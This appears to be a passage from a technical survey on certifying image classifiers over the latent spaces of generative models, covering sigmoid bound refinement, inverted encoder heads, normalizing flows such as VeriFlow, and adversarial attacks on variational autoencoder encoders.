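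Training may not need many changed versions of each image. Wong and Kolter tested this on digits that were rotated, rescaled and moved. They measured the error between a changed test image and the closest image they could find in the learned set. The error was 0.10 when each training image had one changed version and 0.11 when it had a new one each time it was used.

The centre of the ball represents a typical change, which may be far from no change. In Wu and colleagues' training data for shear (a slanting of the digit), the strength always lay between 0.2 and 1.0, so a small ball may leave out the upright digit. A certificate over that ball covers digits with roughly average shear, but does not guarantee robustness to every shear from zero up to some limit.

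### What the radius means

The radius δ is measured in standard deviations of the prior. If σ(x) is 0.5 in some latent dimension, δ = 0.1 lets the code move by up to 0.05 in that dimension. How much the image then changes depends on the decoder.

Suppose two generators each use one latent number, z, for shear. The shear strength is 0.6 + 0.1z in the first and 0.6 + 0.2z in the second. A radius of 0.1 around z = 0 covers strengths from 0.59 to 0.61 in the first and from 0.58 to 0.62 in the second. A classifier certified at radius 0.2 with the first generator therefore has the same guarantee as one certified at 0.1 with the second.

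The same thing happens with trained generators. Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs and set the radius to the largest distance between the encoder's centre and the prior's, measured in prior standard deviations. For the same collection of lighting changes, this gave radii of 17, 25 and 21 at three image resolutions.

Percentiles are easier to interpret. For a set of 12 simulated corruptions of small colour photographs, half of the encoded changes lay within a radius of 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. A ball of radius 5 included all the examples of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but left out fog, frost and snow.

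Wu and colleagues do not report percentiles, so their radii are hard to interpret. Their verifier accepts only linear constraints, which suggests that the "ball" is a box with |zᵢ| ≤ δ. Their generators have eight latent dimensions, so at δ = 0.1 such a box contains about two billionths of the prior probability. But shear has only one parameter, and if one latent dimension controls it and the other seven have no effect, the box covers about 8% of the shears that the prior would produce.

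### Why sigmoid outputs are difficult

Wu and colleagues' generators end in one sigmoid per pixel value, or 784 for handwritten digits and 3,072 for 32 × 32 colour photographs. Earlier verifiers could enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines, but could not improve those lines if the proof failed.

Wu and colleagues add straight pieces to the bounds only where a failed proof shows a need for them. This general technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is well known from other kinds of verification. A verifier could instead use bounds with several pieces from the start, but each extra piece creates another case to consider, and with 784 sigmoids the number of combinations can become enormous.

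The loop begins with the linear bounds that DeepPoly and CROWN use for the sigmoid. Marabou, an existing verifier, treats the ReLUs exactly and searches for a latent code that breaks the property under these bounds. If it finds none, the property is proved. If it finds one, the program compares each pixel value in the counterexample with the sigmoid's true value. If they all match, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the program adds a two-piece linear bound that excludes the wrong value, and Marabou searches again.

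### One refinement step

Suppose a generator has one latent number z between 0 and 4 and produces two pixels, a = s(z) and b = s(4 − z), where s(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) is the sigmoid. As z grows, a brightens from 0.5 to 0.982 and b darkens from 0.982 to 0.5. The classifier is right whenever the brighter pixel exceeds 0.8, so its margin is max(a, b) − 0.8. The margin is smallest at z = 2, where both pixels are 0.881 and the margin is 0.081, so the classifier is right for every z in the range.

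Between 0 and 4, the sigmoid lies above the straight line that joins its two ends. The starting lower bounds are therefore

a ≥ 0.5 + 0.1205z and b ≥ 0.5 + 0.1205(4 − z).

At z = 2 these bounds allow a = b = 0.741, which gives a margin of −0.059, so the verifier reports a counterexample. The counterexample is spurious because s(2) is 0.881.

The program now adds a bound that bends at z = 2 and touches the curve there:

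a ≥ 0.881 + 0.190(z − 2) for z ≤ 2,

a ≥ 0.881 + 0.051(z − 2) for z > 2.

It does the same for b, with 4 − z in place of z. Under the new bounds, a is at least 0.8 whenever z is above 1.58, and b is at least 0.8 whenever z is below 2.42. Together these ranges cover the whole interval, so the second attempt succeeds. The proof is valid because the added bounds exclude no part of the true curve.

A different straight line would not have helped, because any line that stays below the sigmoid at both ends is at most 0.741 in the middle. The image (0.741, 0.741) is also the average of the two end images, so every convex relaxation has to include it.

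If only a had been refined, the bounds would still have allowed both pixels to fall below 0.8 between z = 1.51 and z = 1.58, and the loop would have needed another round. But adding too many bounds at once slows each attempt, so Wu and colleagues add up to 30 in the first round and double the limit in each later round. They prove that every round removes the counterexample just found, but others may remain nearby, so the loop is not guaranteed to end. In the experiments on learned changes, the loop was limited to 20 minutes per proof.

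### How much the refinement gained

Wu and colleagues raised δ in steps of 0.02 for each of the first 100 correctly classified test images and recorded the largest value they could certify. For one digit generator and classifier, the average for shear was 0.104 with linear bounds alone, 0.139 when Marabou also split the ReLUs into cases, and 0.157 with sigmoid refinement.

About two thirds of that gain came from splitting ReLUs. Splitting ReLUs added more than refining sigmoids did in all ten pairs of generator and classifier that Wu and colleagues tested. For fog on colour photographs, the corresponding averages in one pair were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287. The comparison does not include a method that splits the latent set and computes new sigmoid bounds on each part, which is worth trying because there are only eight latent dimensions.

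Refining the bounds only where needed worked better than giving every sigmoid bounds with two or three pieces from the start, which gave an average of 0.137 for shear.

With a larger generator and the same classifier, the best average radius fell from 0.157 to 0.118, even though the classifier was no less robust. Either the larger generator produced more shear per unit of δ or its extra neurons made the proof harder, but the radii alone are not enough to tell which.

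The next experiment fixed δ and counted how many of 100 images the method could certify for each kind of change:

| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
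| Photographs | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Each row shows how quickly certification becomes harder as one set grows. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because each type of change has its own generator. The rotation generator was trained on angles from −60 to 60 degrees, so a small step in its latent space may rotate a digit by a large angle.

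The counts do not separate real failures from proofs that ran out of time. For shear at δ = 0.5, no proofs succeeded, but the average time was 136 seconds, far below the limit, which suggests that most of these runs ended with a real counterexample.

### Doubts about one result, and newer methods

Wu and colleagues also tried their loop on ordinary pixel balls, starting from tighter bounds than DeepPoly's. On one nine-layer sigmoid network, the number of certified images rose from 57 to 96 out of 100. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, point out that at least four of the 96 certificates must be false, because an attack found counterexamples for all but 92 of the images.

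The theory behind the loop is sound, so the fault is probably in the software or in how the experiment was run. The learned-change experiments used different starting bounds, and nobody has shown that they contain the same error. But they rely on the same refinement step, and Wu and colleagues do not give a comparable limit from attacks. The exact counts from these experiments warrant some caution until someone repeats the experiments with another verifier.

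Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, extends branch and bound to sigmoids and other smooth functions. A ReLU can be split at zero, where its slope changes abruptly, but a sigmoid has no such obvious point, so GenBaB looks for the one that leaves the least area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. It computes these points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network.

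In the two-pixel example, splitting a sigmoid's input at 2 gives the same two lower lines as Wu and colleagues' refinement. GenBaB also tightens the upper lines and treats the two sides of the split as separate problems. A graphics card can process many such problems at once. GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound.

On a sigmoid classifier with four layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB certified 58 of 100 difficult images, compared with 28 without splitting. The perturbations were again confined to pixel balls. Shi and colleagues could not run Wu and colleagues' code on these networks, so there is no direct comparison.

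Other researchers have tried to improve the straight lines. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) looks for the tightest relaxation possible without splitting, and *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) automates the choice of lines. Better lines can reduce the number of splits, but as the two-pixel example shows, some true properties can't be proved without a split, however good the lines are.

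*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) both include a benchmark built from the shear generator, so newer verifiers could also be tested on a learned change.

### Training a classifier for the change

Wu and colleagues trained digit classifiers in four ways and tried to certify each classifier against shear. Standard training uses only the original images. Invariant risk minimization looks for a classifier that works equally well across several groups of training data. Adversarial training trains on the worst pixel changes it can find within a fixed distance. Model-based augmentation searches a generator's latent space for variations that the classifier gets wrong and trains on those.

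| Training | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on generated shear | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Model-based augmentation | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

The certified shares are calculated over the first 500 images that each classifier got right, so the images differ slightly between rows. Wu and colleagues describe the property as "targeted" robustness, which usually means ruling out one particular wrong class rather than all nine.

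Model-based augmentation did best at both radii, though it lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on the original digits. Invariant risk minimization and adversarial training were almost equally accurate on generated shear, but at δ = 0.1 the certified share was 37.0% for invariant risk minimization and 73.8% for adversarial training. Accuracy on sampled variations is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. The gap may not be entirely due to robustness, since some networks are harder to analyse than others.

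Model-based augmentation succeeds partly because its training images, like the images in the certificate, come from a learned model of shear. The table doesn't show how the classifier performs on digits sheared by the actual formula.

Wong and Kolter tested classifiers on images that the generator had not produced. On simulated corruptions of colour photographs, adversarial training in the latent space gave an accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 87.7% for training directly on the corrupted images. The difference was larger on three kinds of corruption that were absent from training, 89.9% against 85.0%. With real changes in lighting, a network trained directly on the photographs did better, labelling 45.2% of their pixels correctly, compared with 41.7% for one trained in the latent space.

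### How real are the "real-world" changes?

Wu and colleagues made all their changes with software, adapting them from a collection of simulated image corruptions. Rotation, shear, scale, brightness, contrast and blur all have known formulas, and the fog is also produced by a program. Someone who only wanted a certificate against rotation could analyse the formula without a generator. Wong and Kolter make the same point about their own digit experiments, where they used known transformations to see how closely a learned set matches the true one.

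Such changes are a reasonable test of the verifier, because it must handle the same sigmoids and the same kind of decoder whatever the source of the training images. They also let a researcher check the certificates by shearing each certified digit by many known amounts and looking for errors within the range that the ball represents. Wu and colleagues do not report such a check.

Experiments with simulated changes do not test the step of collecting training pairs from the real world. Software can produce a foggy copy of an image in which every object stays in place. Two photographs of a street, one clear and one foggy, will also differ in traffic, shadows and perhaps camera position. The encoder has to put all of these differences into the code, so the latent ball may contain them too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting suitable pairs could be expensive, and give the example of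 photographing the same street at different times of day.

Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment does use real changes. The data are about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. The task is to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. No lighting counts as the original, so each pair is two photographs of the same scene chosen at random from the 25.

They certified this network by randomized smoothing in the latent space. At a radius of 7.35, which contains half of the encoded lighting changes, 12.4% of pixels had a certified correct label. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly when certification was not required. As with other smoothing certificates, the guarantee is statistical and covers only the smoothed network.

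A deterministic proof for the same photographs would be much harder than anything Wu and colleagues attempted. Even at the lowest resolution, each image has about 70,000 values, nearly 23 times as many as each of their colour photographs, and the lighting generator has 256 latent dimensions, while theirs had eight.

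## How can a certificate cover a real image and not only its reconstruction?

Most latent-space certificates cover only the images that a generator G produces from a set Z of latent codes. Z may surround the code e(x) of a real photograph x, but the reconstruction G(e(x)) is usually not exactly x. If no code in Z produces exactly x, the certificate does not cover the photograph, however small the reconstruction error is.

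Suppose a decoder can only make two-pixel images with equal pixels, G(z) = (z, z), and the encoder returns the average of the two pixels. The image (0.9, 0.5) gets the code 0.7, which decodes to (0.7, 0.7). If the classifier's margin is 0.3 − |a − b| for pixels a and b, then it is 0.3 on every image the decoder can make, so a proof succeeds for any latent set. But the margin on the original image is −0.1, so the classifier gets that image wrong.

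One fix is to account for the reconstruction error in the proof. The user measures how far x is from its reconstruction and proves that the classifier is right on every generated image, even after any pixel change of that size. In the example, each pixel is off by 0.2. Changes of that size can lower the margin to −0.1, so the proof correctly fails.

For photographs, this repair requires the classifier to withstand large pixel changes. Hanspal and Lomuscio trained three decoders for faces of 64 × 64 pixels, and the best had a typical error of 0.051 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. Over 12,288 values, this gives an ℓ2 distance of about 5.7. A pixel ball of that radius includes images in which eight values switch from darkest to brightest, and images with many kinds of noise that look nothing like a decoder's blur.

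GANs pose a further problem because the latent code for a real image has to be found by search. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022) describes a trade-off in StyleGAN. Searching among its 512-number style vectors gives unfaithful reconstructions. Using a separate style vector for each of 18 layers makes the space more expressive but edits worse. The paper also adjusts the generator's weights, though its aim is to find failures rather than prove robustness. A certificate could use the same method, but each photograph would then need its own generator.

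### Replacing the decoder with an inverted encoder

Hanspal and Lomuscio take the decoder out of the proof. They split the classifier f into its early layers φ, which turn an image into a vector of features, and its remaining layers t, which turn the features into class scores, so f(x) = t(φ(x)). After φ they attach an encoding head h, an invertible function that turns the features into a latent code. A decoder learns to turn these codes back into images, so that the latent space behaves like that of a VAE. The verifier then checks

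t(h⁻¹(z)) for every z in Z.

Suppose the code of a real image x, z = h(φ(x)), lies in Z. Since h⁻¹(z) = φ(x), the verifier has checked t(φ(x)), which equals f(x), so the proof covers the image itself. If Z is the segment between the codes of two photographs, the proof covers both photographs.

This argument fails if the head h loses information. Suppose φ returns two features, u₁ and u₂, and h keeps only u₁. The verifier must then fill in u₂, say with 0. If the margin is 1 − u₂, it computes a margin of 1 for every code, but a real image with u₂ = 2 has a margin of −1. An invertible head has to keep u₂, so the latent space must have as many dimensions as there are features.

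An invertible head can still be nearly useless in practice. If it shrinks some direction in feature space by a factor of 1,000, its inverse stretches that direction by the same factor, and a latent interval 0.02 wide becomes a feature interval 20 wide. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore check the singular values of the head's weight matrices, which measure this shrinking and stretching. A VAE also draws its code at random, and a random draw has no inverse, so they define the latent set over the centre and spread that the encoder returns.

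This approach leaves a much smaller network to analyse. With 32 latent dimensions, the verified part has 64 activations, compared with about 5,000 to 200,000 when a separate decoder is used, depending on the decoder. The user can choose where to cut the classifier. A later cut leaves fewer layers to verify and a smaller latent space, but the features may have lost details that a decoder needs to reconstruct the image.

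Unlike AuditAI, the method can start from a classifier that is already trained, as long as its features hold enough detail. Otherwise, the classifier may need retraining along with the head.

In both methods, the guarantee covers a real image only if the encoder places it in the verified set. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* reports a test on 5,000 chest X-rays from a different collection than the training images. Accuracy for pneumonia was 84%, compared with 80% for a classifier certified against pixel changes. The paper suggests that more of the new X-rays fell within AuditAI's verified set. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a classifier can also be right on images outside the set.

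### Does the network help to write its own specification?

Hanspal and Lomuscio anticipate the objection that the early layers of the network under test help to define the latent set, so the network partly determines its own test. They reply that φ and h together are just an encoder, and that h⁻¹ is a less compute-intensive substitute for a decoder followed by φ. On this view, the construction has the same form as the usual one.

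The reply works well for changes that the early layers ignore. If φ gives the same features for a face with and without a beard, the classifier treats the two alike, and a proof of this is not misleading. With a separate encoder and decoder, the same loss of detail would be a flaw, because the classifier would never receive an image with a beard.

This approach works less well for the images between two photographs. The proof covers feature vectors on a path from φ(x₁) to φ(x₂). A third photograph, with the head turned halfway, may have features some distance from that path, so the classifier can misclassify it without contradicting the proof. The vectors on the path may also not be the features of any image.

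The choice of head matters here too. If h is affine, then for feature vectors u₁ and u₂,

h⁻¹((1 − α)h(u₁) + αh(u₂)) = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂.

A straight latent segment then maps back to the straight line between the two feature vectors, whatever weights the head has learned. The certificate depends only on the classifier, and the latent space is used only to draw pictures of the line. Hanspal and Lomuscio found that a single-layer head was enough. They pair this layer with an invertible activation function, which can bend the line.

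They measured the problem of images that miss the set but do not claim to have solved it. For objects with known intermediate poses, they computed the distance from each intermediate image's code to the segment. Most distances were low compared with those in an untrained latent space, and they fell further when training encouraged the encoder and decoder to invert each other. Still, any distance above zero means that the image's code is not on the segment.

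### Head flips, regions and counterexamples

The main experiment used a gender classifier and segments that represent a head flip, in which a face turns the other way. The table gives results for 100 queries on 64 × 64 faces whose original images the classifier labeled correctly.

| What the verifier analysed | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
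| Deeper decoder and classifier | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Inverted head, 32 dimensions | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Inverted head, 64 dimensions | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inverted head, 192 dimensions | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Inverted head, 392 dimensions | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

ResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer network design. At 128 × 128 pixels, with a classifier of 72,000 ReLUs, the inverted heads gave 95 or 96 proofs in under two seconds each. With other classifiers, including ones for traffic signs and rendered 3D objects, they gave 92 to 96 proofs.

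The difference in speed is real, but the two methods verify different properties, so their proof counts are not directly comparable. With a decoder, the segment consists of generated faces, and some of the 39 failures may come from blurred faces unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The segment for an inverted head consists of feature vectors, and the verifier has few layers left to check. If no activation functions remained, checking the segment's two endpoints would be enough. The 32-dimensional head leaves only one layer of activations, which makes 99 proofs out of 100 less surprising.

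The results also confirm that the proof does not require a good decoder. Among the pipelines for the larger faces, the verifier proved 95 queries even for the one with the worst reconstructions, which had an error of 0.23 per value, compared with 0.04 for the best. But a user cannot tell from such poor reconstructions what the proof covers.

Region specifications were much harder to prove. With 32 latent dimensions, the largest radius that Hanspal and Lomuscio could prove was 0.01, and only for under 10% of the queries, although they illustrate such regions with radii of 0.1 and 0.3. This is a serious limit for real images. A region could contain the codes of many photographs, and the proof would cover each of them exactly, but a segment has no width, so the code of a new photograph will almost never lie exactly on it.

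Axis specifications did better, at least along dimensions that training had tied to one attribute or pose. For many images, the classifier was provably robust over almost the full range of such a dimension. Along other dimensions, it was robust only over much smaller intervals, probably because moving along them can change the object itself.

The reconstruction gap also matters when a proof fails. The verifier reports a counterexample as a latent code, which the decoder must turn into an image for the user to see. Hanspal and Lomuscio call the counterexample valid if the classifier also fails on the decoded image. The share of valid counterexamples was 0.34 for faces, 0.70 for clothing and 0.85 for traffic signs.

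A short gradient search from each spurious code raised these shares to 1, 0.96 and 0.92. On faces, the search typically took about three steps, compared with 174 from scratch. So a spurious counterexample usually lies close to a real failure.

### Exact codes from normalizing flows

A normalizing flow F removes the reconstruction error, because every image x has an exact code, F⁻¹(x). *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a flow designed for use with verifiers. Its latent set is meant to cover all typical images of some kind, such as handwritten zeros, not only variations of one image.

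The main building block is an additive coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, z₁ and z₂, and computes

y₁ = z₁, y₂ = z₂ + m(z₁),

where m is an ordinary ReLU network. To invert the layer, one subtracts again: z₂ = y₂ − m(y₁). The network m does not need an inverse of its own. Because m is piecewise affine, so is the layer, and exact verifiers can analyse it.

The coupling layer also preserves volume. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function scales volume near a point. For a coupling layer it is always 1, because one half of the input stays fixed and the other shifts by an amount that depends only on the fixed half. VeriFlow combines coupling layers with invertible affine layers, each of which scales all volumes by a fixed factor, so the determinant of the whole flow is a constant c.

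This constant makes it possible to describe typical images by a simple latent set. The density of an image under the flow is

p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) / |c|,

where p_B is the base distribution, from which the flow draws its codes. Dividing by a constant does not change which of two images has the higher density. The set of images with density above some threshold is therefore exactly what F makes from the codes with density above a corresponding threshold. In a flow with a varying determinant, a code near the centre could produce an image of low density, and this correspondence would break down.

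The remaining step is to choose a base distribution whose high-density set is easy to write down. The density of a Laplace distribution depends only on the ℓ1 norm, ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |z_d|, and falls as the norm grows. Its high-density set is therefore the ball ‖z‖₁ ≤ r, which linear constraints can express. The user can choose any share q and set the radius r(q) so that the ball contains that share of codes drawn from the distribution. F maps this ball to a set of images that Abu Zaid and colleagues call an upper density level set.

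With a flow, a user can check whether a certificate covers a given photograph by computing the ℓ₁ norm of its code. For example, the flow F(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + ReLU(z₁)) generates two-pixel images. The image (0.9, 0.5), which the earlier decoder could not reproduce, has the code (0.9, −0.4), with norm 1.3. In two dimensions, the share of Laplace codes with norm at most r is 1 − (1 + r)e^(−r), which is 37% for r = 1.3. A proof over the top 40% level set would therefore cover the image itself, not only a reconstruction.

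### What the design gives up

The latent space of a flow has as many dimensions as the image has values, so the verifier loses the advantage of a short latent code. Full-size digits need 784 dimensions, compared with 32 for the face decoders.

The constant determinant also limits which distributions the flow can learn. *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (2024) proves that such flows cannot approximate every distribution in KL divergence. The proof uses a density that is flat on a square and slopes down to zero at its edges. A flow that scales all volumes equally cannot make a flat region out of a peaked base distribution. The 2026 version of VeriFlow also learns the distribution of the norm, which relaxes this limit. It fitted the data better than MACow, an earlier flow with a constant determinant, on all 13 image datasets tested.

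VeriFlow also has difficulty with images that form separate groups. A ball is connected and F is continuous, so every level set that VeriFlow learns is connected too. If a single flow covered zeros and ones, any level set containing both digits would also have to include images in between. Abu Zaid and colleagues train a separate flow for each digit, which avoids most of this problem and means that every image in the set should have the same label.

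### Experiments on small digits

The 2024 experiments used digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, flows with three coupling layers, and classifiers with about 90% accuracy. One test checked whether the classifier is confident whenever it predicts a certain digit. Without a flow, the verifier returned pure noise as counterexamples, but when it searched only the flow's top 1% level set, it returned images that resemble sevens and eights. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) had already found the same contrast with an autoencoder, so recognisable counterexamples do not require a flow, but an autoencoder has no radius that corresponds to a chosen share of the images.

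Another test, on the tail of the distribution, checked that the classifier was not confident about unusual digits. The counterexamples were odd-looking digits that the classifier labelled reasonably but with too much confidence.

To measure speed, Abu Zaid and colleagues used Marabou and ERAN (with zonotopes) to prove that a classifier labels everything in part of the top 1% set of zeros as a zero. Both took seconds at most, and the time grew linearly as the classifier's depth increased from one layer to 15. Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN, and it reached the 200-second limit on a larger input set that ERAN handled in 20 milliseconds.

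These proofs cover only part of the level set because an ℓ1 ball is not a zonotope, so ERAN could not start from it. Even a proof over the whole top 1% set would cover only 1% of the images that the flow generates. If the flow fits the data, that proof would leave out about 99% of real zeros.

### How typical are the "typical" images?

In high dimensions, the top 1% contains much more than the clearest zeros, because most codes have similar norms. For a standard Laplace distribution in 100 dimensions, the norm of a random code averages 100. The top 1% ball has a radius of about 78, and a ball that contains 99% of the codes has a radius of only about 125.

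The ball of radius 78 includes regions where random codes almost never fall. For example, it contains the code with 78 in one dimension and 0 in all the others, whereas the largest of the 100 numbers in a random code is usually around 5. It also contains the centre, where the density is highest, although fewer than one random code in a billion has a norm below 50. A point can therefore have high density even if nothing like it ever appears in the data, and training does not push the flow to produce good images from such codes.

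A verifier is likely to find these places because a solver can return an extreme code as easily as an ordinary one. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that solvers tend to return counterexamples from the set's extreme points. Images from those points often looked unlike the training data, even for the top 1% set.

They therefore replaced the Laplace distribution with one whose norm follows a log-normal distribution. In their main setting, the 1% ball has a radius of about 0.85 and the 99% ball a radius of about 8.7, so the radii now differ by a factor of ten. The benefit is clearest for small level sets. With the log-normal norm, a corner of the 1% ball lies about twice as far out as the largest coordinate of an ordinary code at the 99% radius, compared with about 12 times as far with the Laplace base. For the 99% ball, the factor is about 19 with either base, so certificates for nearly all zeros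 still have to include very unusual codes.

Gaussian codes need the same care. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) place a VAE's decoder in front of the network under test and write that a latent ball with a radius of five standard deviations covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That figure is correct for one dimension. In 100 dimensions, a random code has a length of about 10, so the ball contains practically no codes. Toledo and colleagues actually give the verifier a box with each coordinate between −5 and 5, which does contain about 99.99% of the codes.

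### Full-size digits and the cost of a global proof

For the 2026 version, Abu Zaid and colleagues moved to digits of 28 × 28 pixels and tested whether the latent codes of real images of zeros follow the expected distribution. The norms of the codes matched it well, and the largest gap between the expected and observed cumulative shares, 0.0375, could be due to chance. The directions did not match, because positive and negative values should be equally common in every latent dimension, and only about half of the 784 dimensions passed a test for this.

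They conclude that the learned level sets contain the true ones along with some unrealistic images. If so, a proof over the learned sets is still valid for the typical images, though harder to obtain. But the tests do not quite establish this, because a matching norm distribution shows only that the learned set contains the right share of real images. The set could still leave out some typical zeros and include some odd ones.

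A user can avoid the question by calibrating the radius on real images. Suppose 990 of 1,000 held-out images of the digit zero have codes within some radius. Because the flow's inverse is exact, a proof over that ball covers those 990 images exactly, even if the flow models zeros poorly. With a poor flow, though, the ball contains more unrealistic images, and any one of them could make the proof fail.

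Abu Zaid and colleagues want to prove a form of global robustness over such a set. For every code z in the level set, and every image x′ within a small distance ε of F(z), the classifier must give x′ and F(z) the same label. One such proof would replace separate robustness proofs for a share q of the dataset. (The 2026 text has 1 − q here, but its own definition implies q, and their conference poster has q.) Fijalkow and Gupta had wanted to estimate something similar from thousands of separate latent balls.

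If a classifier never changes its answer within ε of any image in the level set, it must give the same answer on the entire set, because the set is connected. No useful classifier would have this property for a flow trained on all ten digits. Even for a flow trained on zeros, the property fails if the classifier labels a single unrealistic image in the set as a six.

The experiment used a flow with a single coupling block and a two-layer classifier with 91% accuracy. With ε = 0.001, Marabou proved the property in 3.7 seconds, about the time it needs to check 170 images separately. With ε = 0.1, the property was false, and the single search became faster than separate checks after 23 images. Since the usual test set has about 1,000 examples of each digit, Abu Zaid and colleagues suggest that a global proof could become faster than separate checks after a fifth of a digit's examples.

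However, Marabou behaved erratically when the problem combined several networks, so they restricted the codes to a small box containing less than 1% of the level set. They call the resulting times optimistic. Covering the whole level set would take more than 100 such boxes. If each took as long as the first, the proof would take over six minutes, whereas verifying 1,000 images separately would take about 22 seconds. Until verifiers can handle the whole level set at once, a global proof saves no time, and the reason to attempt one is that it also covers the images between the test digits.

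## How easily are variational autoencoders attacked, and what can be proved about them?

To certify a photograph, a user usually centres the latent set on the code that the encoder returns for it. If an attacker can move that code a long way by altering the photograph slightly, the latent set moves too, and the proof covers variations of a different image. For example, if the encoder places a handwritten 3 among the 8s, the latent set will be full of codes for 8s.

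The problem is worse for AuditAI, because its classifier receives only the code. Suppose a verifier has proved that every code near that of a healthy chest X-ray gets the label "healthy". If an attacker moves the code of an X-ray with pneumonia into that region, the certificate guarantees that the X-ray will be mislabeled "healthy".

Research on such attacks has mostly concerned VAEs and measures how far the reconstruction changes.

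### Two ways to attack

Let x be the original image and d the attacker's change to it. The encoder maps x to a distribution q(z|x) over codes z, with centre μ(x) and spread σ(x), and the decoder is G.

In a latent attack, the attacker chooses a target image t and looks for a small change that gives x nearly the same code distribution as t:

minimise KL( q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|t) ) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ c.

If both distributions have the same spread σ in every dimension, this divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The attack then moves the input's centre towards the target's, and the decoder produces something like t.

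A maximum damage attack has no target. It looks for the change that moves the reconstruction furthest:

maximise ‖G(z′) − G(z)‖ subject to ‖d‖ ≤ c,

where z′ is a random code for x + d and z is a random code for x. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced this attack.

Both searches usually follow gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the network. They can miss the worst change, so a failed attack does not show that the VAE is safe.

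### Early demonstrations

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried the latent attack on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. They used 25 pairs of original and target images and varied the penalty on the size of the change to the original. Changes as small as those typical of attacks on classifiers barely altered the reconstructions. As the change grew, the reconstruction approached the target roughly in proportion. VAEs were slightly more resistant than autoencoders without randomness.

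Tabacof and colleagues found the same proportionality in classifiers when they looked at the scores before they were converted to probabilities. Classifiers seem more fragile than autoencoders partly because a label flips as soon as one score overtakes another, whereas a reconstruction has no such threshold.

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a practical use for the attack. A sender compresses a picture of a kitten into a latent code, which a receiver decodes. If an attacker supplied the picture, the receiver may see something else, such as a request for money.

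In one experiment, the attacker tried to make 100 house numbers decode as zeros. The latent attack produced about 85 convincing zeros, while an attack aimed directly at matching the target's reconstruction produced about 5. On handwritten digits the two worked equally well, and on celebrity faces the direct attack did slightly better. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect on the digits.

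The latent attack was also fast, taking about four minutes for 1,000 images. But the changes were not always subtle. Of 12 altered house numbers that Kos and colleagues show, two look like zeros before the VAE processes them, and two more can be read as either a zero or the original digit.

### Attacks on the encoders of image generators

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion run diffusion on the codes of a VAE instead of on pixels. The "attacker" is often the owner of a photograph, who alters it before publication to stop others from using it to imitate a face or an artistic style.

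*CAT* (2025) finds that these protective changes work largely by distorting the latent code. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that attacks are much less effective without access to the encoder's gradients. Both results suggest that the encoder is the vulnerable part.

In *VOID*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how sensitive the centre and the spread are in five such encoders. They used the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant was between 0.63 and 0.88 for the centre and between 3.9 and 12.8 for the spread. VOID therefore amplifies the encoder's noise instead of steering its centre, and also weakens the guidance that later steps use to restore the image. Across ten imitation methods, the average FID was 365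 with VOID and 113 with the strongest earlier protection; a higher FID means the generated images are less like real ones.

Even with a constant below 1, the centre could move a long way, because small changes to many pixels add up. For example, changing every value of a 512 × 512 colour image by 0.03 moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 27.

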